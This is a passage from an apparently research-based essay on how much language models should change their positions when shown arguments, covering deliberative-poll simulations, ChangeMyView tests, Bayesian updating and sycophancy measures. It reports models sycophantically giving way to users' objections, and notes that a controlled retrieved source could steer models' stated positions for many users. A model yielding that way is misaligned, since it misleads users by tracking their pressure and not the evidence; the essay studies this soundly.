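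In the Shin-Kori debates, the researchers restated to each agent the real respondent's first answer, which often differed from the agent's own answer after the summaries. Final support for resuming was then between 43% and 54%, closer to the panel's 59%. But among agents whose own answer had differed from the restated one, 88% to 100% finished on the side they had been told they supported. The better fit comes from telling the agents which side they supported, so it is little evidence of how they respond to reasons.

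### The same argument from different speakers

In another test, Jang and colleagues gave each Shin-Kori agent one argument against its current position and changed only the label that identified the speaker. The share of agents that switched sides was:

| Label on the argument | GPT-6 Sol | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own last turn | 93% | 81–93% |
| No label | 75% | 36–91% |
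| An expert who has studied the issue | 34% | 15–76% |
| Another participant | 18% | 10–57% |

The argument was the same in every row, so its quality can't explain these differences. The 93% fits the results of restating a position, since an agent that appears to have just argued for halting goes on to choose halting. More surprisingly, in all six models, crediting the argument to an expert made it less effective than leaving it unlabelled. Hovland and Weiss's students responded more to trustworthy sources than to untrustworthy ones, though that study had no unlabelled articles for comparison.

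The low figure for other participants matters most for simulating a deliberative poll, because much of the change in opinion in these polls seems to come from what people hear from one another. Agents that discount an argument because a fellow participant made it lack the response most important to simulating group discussion.

None of this was visible in the transcripts. Two other AI models scored GPT-6 Sol's debates for respect, reasoning and engagement with earlier points. Groups in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well on nearly every measure as groups in which many did. A researcher reading the debates would find agents answering one another politely and giving reasons for both sides, and could easily conclude that the arguments had changed the agents' minds.

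### Whether one reply changes one mind

A model can get a group's average shift right even when it is wrong about every individual. To test individual changes of mind, Chen and colleagues collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where posters mark the replies that changed their minds. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models then played the poster, with no information about the person beyond the post, and judged whether each reply had changed the poster's view.

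The measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini, which was right about 54% of the time, to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, which was right about 59% of the time.

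The models had similar overall accuracy but made very different mistakes. GLM-4.7 mostly rejected replies that had worked on the real poster, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly accepted replies that had failed. Chen and colleagues also asked the models to judge the same exchanges as outside observers, which changed the answers dramatically. Their error rates give these shares of replies that a model judged persuasive:

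| Model and role | Replies that had worked | Replies that had not |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7, as the poster | 38% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as the poster | 84% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as an observer | 24% | 17% |

Gemini accepted about 80% of all replies when it played the poster and about 20% when it played an observer. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers. Chen and colleagues suggest that sycophancy explains the difference, because a model playing the poster faces the challenger directly and tends to give way, but has less reason to do so when it is judging someone else's conversation.

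The models were also persuaded by different kinds of replies than people were. Replies that introduced new vocabulary were more likely to persuade real posters, but the models were more receptive to replies that stayed close to the wording of the post. Purely emotional replies convinced people 42% of the time and the models 24%, but only 1% of the replies were purely emotional, so this gap could easily be due to chance.

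The kappa of 0.178 may be low partly because the posters' verdicts were hard to predict. Whether a stranger changes their mind depends on their experience, their mood and whether they read the reply, and the models could not know any of these. Some replies counted as failures may also have persuaded the poster later in the conversation. The study gives no figures for how well other people could guess the posters' verdicts, and they might not do much better than 59%. However, the models agreed with one another more than with the posters, which suggests that they share some idea of a persuasive reply that differs from the posters' own.

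### From a persona to the model itself

The models in these studies answered as personas, so the overshoots and reversals don't show that a model's own position moves too far or in the wrong direction. GPT-5.1's hostility is its portrayal of how Democrats and Republicans feel, and the model has no opposing party of its own. A model can answer the policy questions as itself, but those answers may have little to do with the ones it gives as a persona.

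Jang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol whether South Korea should give priority to adapting to climate change, for instance with flood defences, or to expanding renewable energy. Without a persona, the model chose adaptation in 1% of its answers. When told only that it was a South Korean citizen, it chose adaptation 19% of the time, and with full personas it did so 97% of the time. An argument for adaptation could therefore raise that share by up to 99 percentage points without a persona, but by only 3 points with full personas. A small shift among the personas would not show that the model itself is rigid.

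A model playing a Shin-Kori panellist should also be judged by a different standard from a model answering as itself. The persona should end up where such panellists did, even if they were mistaken about the reactors. A model that answers as itself and favours halting construction after reading both summaries disagrees with 59% of a South Korean panel, but that isn't in itself an error. To show that the model had moved too far, a critic would have to find a fault in how it responded to the arguments.

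If a model playing a citizen changes its answer because of irrelevant text, a speaker's label or its own earlier words, rather than the arguments, there is a concern that the same things might also change the model's own positions, since the same network produces both. Cisneros-Velarde found that irrelevant arguments could move two small models answering without personas, which gives this concern some support. But the size of these effects has to be measured again without the persona, because the Reddit study found that changing a model's role can change how readily it yields by a factor of four.

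A model could reproduce the Dallas participants' shifts exactly, for each proposal and party, and still give up its own answer as soon as a user objected.

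## How much the evidence itself would justify moving

A model that gives up a sound answer just because a user objects has made a mistake, even if people would have done the same. An objection without a reason provides hardly any evidence against the answer. This suggests the rival standard that a model should change its position exactly as far as the new evidence warrants. Probability theory gives a way to calculate how far that is when a claim is either true or false.

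### Bayes' rule

The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false

Take the claim that a $15 minimum wage would noticeably reduce employment, and someone who thinks it 30% likely. A new study of one city reports job losses. If such a study would report losses 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 4. A second study, independent of the first, may then point the other way:

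| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 30% |
| One study for the claim (ratio 4) | 0.43 × 4 = 1.71 | 63% |
| The same, plus an equally strong study against (ratio 1/4) | 1.71 × 1/4 = 0.43 | 30% |
| The same, plus a weaker study against (ratio 1/2) | 1.71 × 1/2 = 0.86 | 46% |

The presentation in the last row is balanced by number, with one study on each side, but the studies differ enough in strength to justify a rise of 16 percentage points. A model that always returned to its starting position after reading both sides would fail to account for that difference.

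The order of the studies doesn't matter, because multiplication gives the same result either way. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls this path independence. By this standard, a test of a balanced briefing should find no order effect.

The size of the shift, however, depends on the starting point. The study that takes one person from 30% to 63% takes someone who starts at 90% only to 97%. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing shifts in the natural logarithm of the odds, where a ratio of 4 always adds about 1.39. But this method fails at the end of the scale. *Hearsay or Fact* (2026) points out that a model already reporting 100% can't go higher, so its answer can't show whether a supporting sentence influenced it.

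### Familiar arguments and selected ones

A likelihood ratio depends on what the reasoner has already taken into account. If the 30% already reflects the study of job losses, reading the study again has a ratio of 1 and justifies no shift. The same briefing can therefore justify a large shift in someone new to the subject and almost none in a model whose training covered every argument in it.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, tested how far models shift their own positions when the evidence justifies almost no shift. They chose 349 claims on which users are very unlikely to have evidence that a model lacks, generated 32 prompts per claim expressing varying confidence in it, and discarded prompts that contained new evidence. The score is the slope of the model's expressed confidence against the user's, in log odds, multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means that the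 model's confidence moves about a fifth as far as the user's. In August 2026, leading models scored from about 0 (Claude Fable 5) to 28 (GLM-5.2) in conversation. When users instead assigned a task that took the claim for granted, scores ranged from 17 to 70, and Fable 5 scored 19. Zero is the right score on this test, but a model that ignored everything users told it would also score zero.

A familiar argument can still be a good reason to change position. Bayes' rule describes a reasoner who has worked out every consequence of what they know, and neither people nor models have. An argument that puts two well-known facts together may show them something they overlooked in their first answer. Some change is then sensible, but the rule doesn't specify how much.

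The way someone chose the evidence also affects its weight. Imagine that an opponent of the minimum wage has five independent studies to choose from, each with the same 80% and 20% chances of reporting losses, and shows the reader one that does. The relevant question is now how likely the opponent was to find at least one:

if the claim is true: 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97%

if the claim is false: 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

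The ratio is about 1.5, so the reader should move from 30% to 39% rather than 63%. If the opponent had twenty studies to choose from, they would almost certainly find one that reported losses whether or not the claim was true, so the reader should stay at about 30%. But if the opponent searched all five studies and found none that reported losses, that would be strong evidence against the claim. A weak one-sided case can therefore justify moving away from its conclusion, and researchers shouldn't assume that every such move by a model is an error.

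People seem to allow for an adviser's motives. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites recent research in which a Bayesian model of this kind best captured how people weigh advice. AI models have trouble discounting even plainly bad evidence when it is mixed with other sources. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reliably detected fabricated statistics when they examined a source alone, but treated them as valid when they combined several sources. A balanced briefing also combines sources, so a model could give full weight to a false argument that it would reject if it saw the argument alone.

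### Why nobody can plan to be persuaded

Before reading the study, the person at 30% can calculate what it might do. The chance that it will report losses is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. In that case the probability of the claim rises to 63%. Otherwise it falls to about 10%. The average of the two possible results, weighted by their chances, is the starting point:

0.38 × 63% + 0.62 × 10% ≈ 30%

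Whatever the evidence, if both possible outcomes would raise the probability of a claim, that probability should already have been higher. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this law in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and illustrated it with witch trials, in which accusers took both fleeing and staying as proof of guilt.

A deliberative standard can predict a direction without breaking this law, because the law applies to what the reasoner knows, and someone who knows more can often predict which way the reasoner will move. In the example, the reader's probability will rise from 30% to 52% on average if the claim is true, and fall to 20% on average if it is false. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* explains the same point, and *What's BLUF?*, a forum post about forecasting, argues that good forecasts should therefore tend to drift towards the truth. Anyone who has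 seen the results from Dallas can say that the case for a savings bond for newborn children loses support when people examine it. The Dallas delegates didn't know what they were going to hear, so their predictable shift doesn't show that they reasoned badly.

A model, however, may know the result of the poll before it opens the booklet. People turned against the savings bond after hearing both sides, which gives the model some reason to doubt the bond in advance. A model that has already allowed for this has no reason to expect the booklet to lower its support further. If its developers required its support to fall as far as the delegates' did at every reading, it would have to start from a position that it expected to abandon. The direction of a human shift is a fair prediction of a model's shift only if the model hasn't already taken the same information into account.

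The law also leads to a test that needs no answer key. If a model is reasoning well, its starting position shouldn't predict which way it will move. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had six models reason step by step about forecasting questions, decisions on academic papers and opinions from the ChangeMyView forum. GPT-4o judged the position expressed at each step, and the researchers fitted this line:

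shift = M × starting position + constant

M should be zero, but it was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. This means the models' reasoning tended to move them further towards the side they already favoured. M averaged 0.037 on forecasting and 0.103 on ChangeMyView. On ChangeMyView, a model that started 10 percentage points higher therefore moved about one point further upwards at each step.

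A positive M isn't always a fault, because a model whose first answers are too cautious would also move outwards as it reasoned, and its answers would improve. On the forecasting questions, though, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions. Nobody can check accuracy this way on the ChangeMyView questions.

People's starting opinions also predict their shifts, but in the opposite direction, as in the online groups that Goyal and colleagues studied. A model trained to match the human pattern could replace one predictable shift with another.

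### Separating sycophancy from updating

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) applied Bayes' rule to models' stated probabilities, including those on moral questions without an agreed answer. They asked each model how likely an outcome was, how likely it was given some further information, and how likely that information would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. From these answers they calculated how likely the model should have judged the outcome after receiving the information, given its own estimates. They then repeated the question with someone else's opinion added ("Emma believes …") and with the user's own ("I believe …").

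Their first measure of sycophancy is the difference between the last two conditions. The information and the opinion are the same in both, so any extra movement is a response to the user. For GPT-4o-mini, another person's opinion added 0.323 to the log odds, and attributing it to the user added a further 0.075. Together these would raise a probability of 50% to 58% and then to 60%. A simple before-and-after test would count all ten points as sycophancy, instead of about two. Llama 3.2 1B hardly responded to another person's opinion, but the same opinion attributed to the user would have moved it from 50% to about 76%.

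This measure uses the response to the third person as a baseline, which may not be reasonable. Emma's belief that an action is moral is weak evidence that it is, so eight points could be too many. The researchers' second measure avoids this assumption by comparing each answer with the Bayesian one. Suppose a model's own figures imply 63%. If it answers 70% and the user's opinion raises this to 80%, its error grows from 7 points to 17. If it answers 50% and the opinion raises this to 60%, its error shrinks from 13 points to 3. Atwell and colleagues found both effects. When GPT-4o-mini had moved too far, the user's opinion increased its typical error by about 10 points, and when it hadn't moved far enough, the opinion reduced the error by about as much. Overall, the error barely changed. A model can therefore reach the right answer because two errors cancel out, and a shift that matched the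 human one could hide the same problem.

The Bayesian answer is only as accurate as the figures used to calculate it. Without any opinion in the prompt, each of the six models stated probabilities that were far from consistent with one another, with typical errors between 20 and 45 percentage points. A model could also score perfectly on consistency while being inaccurate, if it wrongly considered every study worthless and ignored them all. Training for consistency had mixed results. After Llama 3.2 1B learned from its own most consistent answers, the extra effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the model's response to a third person rose from about zero to 0.657.

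Shapira and colleagues looked at the opposite danger, that a model which resists users also resists good information. Claude Opus 5 resisted most users' suggestions, but it also adopted only 27% of those from apparently trustworthy sources, against 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. They judge a shift by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. Sonnet 5's 98% can therefore be reasonable even though many of the answers it adopted were wrong, because it could not have known that a given textbook was mistaken.

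Their further experiments suggest that the two tendencies are hard to separate. Users' false claims had about the same effect whether the model expected the user or only a private grader to see its answer, so a wish to please the reader doesn't seem to explain the shifts. Instructions not to defer to users also made models less responsive to reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated across frontier models (0.87). In two small open models, the researchers used only examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 of the billions of weights (the numbers that determine a model's output) and set them to zero. The models then gave way to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

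One of these experiments comes close to a case where the right shift is known. The researchers told models that a source was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Suppose a model is 90% sure of answer A on a question with ten options, and a source that is right 90% of the time chooses B. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the model should now be evenly divided between A and B, because the two are equally reliable. If the source is right only half the time, the model should still favour A over B by nine to one. Models did follow more accurate sources more often, as they should, but how often they adopted a source's answer doesn't show whether they moved by the right amount.

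Real sources rarely come with such a figure, so researchers can disagree about how a model should respond to them. In *Correction or Manipulation*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) had simulated users challenge seven models, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Some users named a textbook without reporting what it said. Naming a textbook made five of the models more likely to give way than plain disagreement did, and it made four worse at telling good corrections from bad ones. Basta and colleagues hold that a citation the model can't check should have no more effect than plain disagreement. The textbook in Shapira and colleagues' study was also just a sentence in the prompt, but they treat Opus 5's reluctance to follow it as a possible failure. The right response depends on how often such claims are true when people make them, which neither study measured.

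### Giving each argument a number

Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, built a system that makes these judgements explicit. It controls AI agents that play participants in a debate, so it is a tool for simulating people, and it doesn't measure how a model's own position moves. One program extracts the arguments from each message and another scores their strength from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then updates the agent's position, and the language model writes a reply to fit. Each argument changes the log odds by:

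± ln(1 + strength × uptake)

The sign is positive for an argument in favour and negative for one against. Uptake, also from 0 to 1, sets how open the agent is to new arguments. A separate setting, anchoring, controls how strongly it holds to its starting position. When two arguments on the same side are nearly the same, only the stronger one counts, so an opponent gains nothing by repeating a point in different words.

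In effect, the formula gives each argument a likelihood ratio of 1 + strength × uptake. An argument of strength 0.8 with an uptake of 0.4 has a ratio of 1.32, which would raise a probability from 30% to 36%. No argument can more than double the odds. These are the designers' choices, and the results depend heavily on them. In debates on compulsory voting, agents built on GPT-4o-mini began at 0.93 on a scale from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). After 15 rounds against an opponent following a fixed procedure, they finished at 0.81 with an uptake of 0.2 and at −0.49 with an uptake of 1. Anyone can check how the system reached either position, but the formula doesn't show which uptake is correct.

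Yang and colleagues compared the formula with the recorded opinions of 2,495 people in online discussions. Of these, 1,379 didn't change their answer, 542 moved in the direction of the arguments they had received, and 400 moved against them. Both groups that moved shifted by an average of about 3.1 points out of ten. With the same rules for everybody, the formula predicted final opinions only slightly better than assuming that nobody would move (an error of 0.466 against 0.489, on a scale from −1 to 1). It did much better for the 542, but the researchers could identify them only after seeing their final opinions. The single uptake that best fit the whole sample was low, mostly because over half of the people didn't move. This describes the participants' behavior and is no reason to think that a low uptake is right for a model.

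### Where the ratios run out

For most policy arguments, nobody knows the likelihood ratio. One argument against nuclear power in the 2021 briefing book is that the plants are tempting targets for terrorists. To give it a ratio, a researcher would have to estimate how much more likely the argument would be to appear if the proposal were bad than if it were good. The researcher would also have to define "bad" by deciding what counts as a drawback. The calculation works better for narrower claims, such as how often an attack would release radiation, but experts may disagree about those too.

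A position on a proposal is also not a probability. Someone who answers 6 out of 10 on the minimum wage doesn't mean that it is 60% likely to be true. The answer combines beliefs about what would happen with judgements about how much each consequence matters. In a simple version, support for the proposal falls in proportion to the probability of job losses:

change in support = −weight × change in probability

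The first study raises the probability by 0.33. A person who gives job losses a weight of 3 should therefore move down by one point, and a person who gives them a weight of 9 by three points. Both changes are correct responses to the same evidence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their single scale doesn't capture such trade-offs between values.

People can also rationally disagree about the facts, and even move in opposite directions after reading the same report, if they bring different background assumptions. Say that two people think it 50% likely that a new reactor is safe, and the manufacturer publishes a reassuring report. One trusts the company and considers the report four times as likely if the reactor is safe as if it isn't. The other believes that companies mostly publish such reports when they have something to hide, and considers it half as likely if the reactor is safe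 as if it isn't. Following the same rule, the first should move to 80% and the second to 33%.

Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, in *Change My View*, apply this idea to the 2018 Senate hearing on Brett Kavanaugh, then a nominee to the Supreme Court, and Christine Blasey Ford, who had accused him of sexual assault. Before the hearing, 42% of Americans were unsure whom to believe. Afterwards 22% were unsure, while 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. In the researchers' model, evidence affects a conclusion only through an intermediate belief, such as whether a witness is reliable:

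gap on the conclusion = leverage × gap on the intermediate belief

The leverage is how much more likely the conclusion is if the intermediate belief is true than if it is false. If the leverage is 0.6 and, after the testimony, one person thinks the witness is 80% likely to be reliable while another thinks 20%, they will differ by 36 percentage points on the conclusion. If they first narrowed their disagreement about the witness to 30 points, they would differ by only 18 on the conclusion. The polling fits this account, but ordinary partisan loyalty could also explain it.

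This limits the idea that a briefing justifies one particular shift, because a model could start from either person's assumptions. The limit may matter less in practice. Coppock found that people with very different opinions usually move in the same direction when given the same information, and the parties in Dallas mostly moved closer together. Opposite moves may therefore be fairly rare when both sides accept the source of the information.

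### What human shifts could supply

Since the likelihood ratios are missing, it is tempting to estimate them from how far people move. The trouble is that people don't follow Bayes' rule reliably. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes several ways in which they depart from it, including a model by the economist David Grether. In that model, leaving aside errors in how people use their starting odds:

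odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (likelihood ratio)^β

A β of 1 means a person updates correctly, a lower β means they underreact to the evidence, and a higher β means they overreact. With a β of 0.5, a study with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves a person only as far as a ratio of 2 would justify, so someone at 30% moves to 46%. An observer who sees only that shift can't tell whether the person underreacted to strong evidence or responded correctly to weaker evidence.

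The relative strength of two arguments is easier to recover. In the first example, the study for the claim had a ratio of 4 and the weaker study against it had a ratio of 1/2. Measured in log odds, the shift after both is half the shift after the first one alone:

(β ln 4 − β ln 2) ÷ (β ln 4) = 0.5

Because β cancels out, people who underreact and people who overreact give the same balance ratio. Human readers' shifts could therefore show how strong the case against a claim is compared with the case for it, even if the size of those shifts is a poor guide to how far a model should move. This works only if people underreact or overreact equally to both sides and haven't already heard one of the cases. They must also respond to the evidence and not to the manner of the person presenting it. Freeborn and colleagues give some reason to doubt this last condition. In 3,051 ChangeMyView debates,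 concessions and empathy predicted that a reply would change someone's mind, while the use of logic and evidence slightly predicted that it wouldn't. However, an AI model labelled the replies with little human checking, and the researchers didn't control for the replies' length or topic.

People can also supply the weights, which evidence about employment can't provide. A deliberative poll could ask participants, before and after the event, how likely they think job losses are and how much they support a $15 minimum wage. If the average probability rose by 0.33 and support fell by one point, their implied weight on job losses would be about 3, provided that nothing else had changed their minds. A model could then take the probability from the research and the weight from the participants. If the model's probability already reflected the studies in the briefing, reading it wouldn't change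 that probability or the model's position.

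## Where the comparison with people fails and how a test can allow for it

Even a model that adopted the values of a deliberative poll's participants would differ from them in other ways. It answers alone, it may have read the arguments and the result beforehand, and it has no wages or taxes at stake. Some of these differences are reasons for the model to change its own position more than the participants did, some are reasons to change it less, and others mean that researchers should measure something else.

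### One respondent and several hundred

A poll's net shift averages the changes in position of people with different values, who can sensibly shift in opposite directions, whereas a model that answers as itself has only one position to change.

A model asked the same question 500 times is still one respondent. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol, without assigning it a persona, to choose between two positions on each of eight South Korean policy questions. On six of them it chose the same side at least 99% of the time, whereas the South Koreans who answered the original surveys never split more unevenly than 70 to 30. The researchers had turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words, which makes its answers more uniform. But even with the randomness on, repetition only gives a more precise estimate of that one respondent's position, without adding anyone who sees the question differently.

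A model's starting position affects which people it should be compared with, but isn't a reason for it to move more or less. On the savings bond for newborn children, the Democrats in Dallas started at 6.82 and fell by 3.31 points. The Republicans started at 2.68, so they couldn't have fallen that far without leaving the scale. A model that starts at 3 should therefore be compared with participants who also started near 3. The researcher also has to subtract the change among control group members who started at the same point.

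### Arguments and results the model has already read

Arguments that a model has already taken into account justify less movement than new ones. Researchers can roughly estimate how much is new by asking the model to list the main arguments on each side before it reads the briefing. If it lists seven of the eight arguments in the nuclear power table, only one is new to it. The list doesn't show whether the model used the other seven when it gave its first answer.

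A bigger problem is that the model may already know the poll's result. Anyone can download the Dallas participants' answers from Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, which is where Wali and Tayyab got them. A model that has learned the result might start near the participants' final position and hardly move, which would look like rigidity. Or it might recognise the poll from the briefing and move to the published result, which would look like a perfect match even if it had ignored the arguments. A researcher can ask the model what the poll found, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that the result had no influence. A poll that took place after the model's training data ended is safer, as is one whose organisers agree to withhold the results until the test is over.

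### Nothing carried home and nothing at stake

Someone who changes their mind at a deliberative poll keeps the new opinion afterward and may vote on it. Because a model normally starts each conversation with no memory of the last, a mistaken change does less lasting damage. This is a reason to let a model change its position somewhat more readily than a person would.

Two features of current chatbots weaken this argument. The first is that some keep memories of earlier conversations. In October 2026, OpenAI added a subsection on using context to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the subsection explains how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people want. These memories are about the user, but a note that someone distrusts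 nuclear power could still affect the model's later answers on the subject. The second feature is that ChatGPT may drop the oldest part of a very long conversation, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains. A model could then lose the briefing and keep only the answer it gave after reading it. A researcher who wants to know whether a change lasts has to ask again later in the same conversation, and then in a new one with memory switched on.

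A model also has nothing to gain or lose from most policies. A restaurant owner and a dishwasher on $9 an hour have different interests in a $15 minimum wage. Wali and Tayyab cite the psychologist Ziva Kunda's work showing that people's goals bias how they evaluate evidence. A model without such interests should find it easier to accept an unwelcome fact, so it has reason to move further than people do on factual questions. But interests are also legitimate reasons for an opinion. If the dishwasher's support falls because the job might disappear, a model has no reason to copy that part of the shift, since it has no job to lose.

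Questions about AI are an exception, because the companies that build the models have a commercial interest in the answers. For example, one of the proposals that Hewitt and colleagues used concerns whether chatbots should use people's past conversations to personalise replies. In the tests by Triedman and Shmatikov, every model that answered the full set of issues agreed in all its baseline runs that AI is beneficial for society. The models may be right, but it would be unwise to assume that they are impartial about AI.

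### The same shift in millions of conversations

When 500 people misjudge an argument, some of their errors cancel out, but a model can repeat the same error in every conversation that contains the same text. OpenAI's 2025 Spec already refers to systems with hundreds of millions of users. Competition between models gives only limited protection. Triedman and Shmatikov compared how individual arguments affected different models and found a median correlation of 0.72 between models from the same family and 0.51 between models from different families. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the main exception and showed almost no correlation with the others.

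A user's argument affects one conversation, but a web page retrieved by a search tool can affect many. Triedman and Shmatikov warn that anyone who controls an authoritative source could influence the positions that models express to everyone who asks. The number of people affected is therefore a good reason for a model to change its position less in response to a single retrieved source, but a weak reason to ignore a user's argument.

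A model's reach is not a reason for it to avoid influencing people at all. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, points out that a model trained to have no effect on people's beliefs would have to lie to stop them changing their minds. Stray proposes that as many people as possible on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and that the percentage who agree should be the same on both sides. An answer that 70% of supporters and 70% of opponents consider fair would meet the second condition, but one that 90% of supporters and 50% of opponents consider fair would not, although the average is the same. This measure works even if the model states no position, so it suits the concern about reach better than any target for how far the model should change its position.

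### Getting a stable answer

All these comparisons require a reliable score for the model's position, which neutral wording alone doesn't provide. After Triedman and Shmatikov rewrote their questions neutrally, all five models still favoured the "pro" side on most issues, from 58% of them for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of those proposals may deserve support, but in every run Llama also favoured keeping the US penny in circulation, while seven other models overwhelmingly favoured getting rid of it.

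A researcher can reduce this tilt by asking about the proposal and its opposite:

corrected position = (support for the proposal + 10 − support for its opposite) ÷ 2

On a scale from 0 to 10, a model that rates the proposal 7 should rate its opposite 3. If it rates the opposite 5, it is tilted toward agreement, and its corrected position is 6, the average of 7 and the reversed score of 5. Subtracting a baseline rating, taken before the model reads the text, removes this tilt only if the tilt is the same after reading.

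Findings differ on how serious the wording problem is. Triedman and Shmatikov cite work by Paul Röttger and colleagues in which small rewordings and forced choices changed models' answers. They also cite a study by Jared Moore and colleagues in which large models were consistent across paraphrases, sometimes more so than people.

The set of permitted answers can matter even more than the wording. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol's personas to choose between two kinds of housing support for families, and 98% chose looser income limits on loans. When the personas received the full list of options from the original survey, fewer than 3% put either of those two policies among their top two choices. Almost 99% included a third policy, dedicated housing supply, compared with 34% of real respondents. The 98% had therefore chosen between two policies that hardly any persona wanted most. A test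 that offers a model only two answers could misrepresent the model's own position in the same way.

The order of the options can make a model appear to hold a position when it has none. Without a persona, GPT-6 Sol chose the looser income limits 49% of the time. The researchers had turned off the model's randomness and shuffled the options, so this even split probably means that the model was mostly choosing by order. The order of the rest of the text matters too. Gemini 2.0 Flash moved in the opposite direction from people on two of the five questions about political opponents when Wali and Tayyab put the briefing before the persona, and on none when they put the persona first.

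Refusals can leave even the direction of a shift unknown. If a model answers in 60% of runs and those answers average 7, its average over all runs could lie anywhere between these values, depending on what it would have answered in the other 40%:

lowest = 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.2

highest = 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.2

If the model answers in 95% of runs after reading a text, with an average of 6, the average across all runs, including those where it didn't answer, could be anywhere from 5.7 to 6.2. The true shift could be anything from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 2. Researchers should therefore offer "I'd rather not say" as an answer in every condition.

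Researchers also have to decide whether to show the model its earlier answer. Wali and Tayyab hid it, because the people in Dallas filled in the second questionnaire without seeing their first. Showing the answer would instead test whether the model abandons a position it has already stated. Both tests are useful, but only the one with the answer hidden resembles a deliberative poll, and the match is imperfect because people may remember what they said. Hiding the answer also means that no single conversation contains a change of position.

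### Rules about voicing political views

A model's answer to a political question may reflect its developer's rules more than its response to the arguments. OpenAI's 2025 Spec sets default behaviours that users and developers can override, partly to handle tensions such as the one between staying politically neutral and helping a user explore ideas. This neutrality still allows political discussion, and OpenAI has described an earlier version of the Spec as supporting people's freedom to explore and debate any topic, however controversial.

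OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the Model Spec of October 29, 2026, which is organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America, supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone really wants or "what future society should choose". He finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

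Anthropic gives Claude similar guidance. In the constitution it published in January 2026, it asks Claude to lean towards balanced information on political questions and, in general, not to volunteer political opinions, much like a professional who serves the public. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue.

Developers also test for this behaviour. When OpenAI measures political bias, one fault it looks for is a model acting as if it had personal political opinions, according to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. But models only partly follow the published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models on 2,360 prompts, with other language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% and did worse on some important rules, including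 avoiding political manipulation.

These rules make a small shift hard to interpret. A model that answers 5 out of 10 before and after every text may be unaffected by the arguments, or it may be following its developer's rule against taking sides. Forcing it to choose a number gets around the rule, but ordinary users may never see the resulting position. A good test would collect both free and forced answers. If the free answers stay neutral while the forced ones move, the arguments are affecting the model even though its conversations don't show it.

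Companies can change the instructions and filters around a model without announcing it. Wali and Tayyab therefore say their results apply to the systems the companies offered at the time, not to the underlying models. A test should record the date and any instructions the model received, because a later shift in its positions may come from such a change rather than from the arguments.

### Human figures that go out of date

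Human results also become outdated. The Dallas poll took place in 2019, and Wali and Tayyab list its age among the limitations of their study. A question's meaning can change even if its wording stays the same. Inflation has since made a $15 minimum wage a more modest proposal, so the Democrats' fall of almost two points was a reaction to a somewhat different policy.

Poll results can go out of date for other reasons too. Arguments that were new to participants may since have become familiar, in which case repeating the poll would produce a smaller shift. People may also start from a different position, with more or less room to move. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration for this reason, and they expect many of the questions they kept to need new polls before long. They think questions about AI are especially likely to date quickly, yet their chatbot questions come from a 2023 poll.

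A full deliberative poll is too expensive to repeat every year, but researchers could use an ordinary survey to ask a new sample the opening questions each year, and drop any proposal on which average opinion has moved a long way. This wouldn't detect every change, since the average answer can stay the same while people's reasons for it change. Recent polls are better because their facts are more current and models are less likely to have been trained on the results.

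### An illustrative test

Researchers could allow for these problems with a test like the following, in which all the scores are invented. A model rates a proposal to encourage new nuclear plants from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Each score is an average over many new conversations, several wordings (including the opposite proposal) and both orders of the arguments. The model never sees its earlier answers and, for simplicity, never declines to answer.

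| Condition | Average position |
|---|---|
| No text | 6.0 |
| No text, asked again in new conversations | 6.1 |
| Irrelevant text | 6.2 |
| Balanced text, two arguments for and two against | 5.7 |
| Four arguments for | 8.4 |
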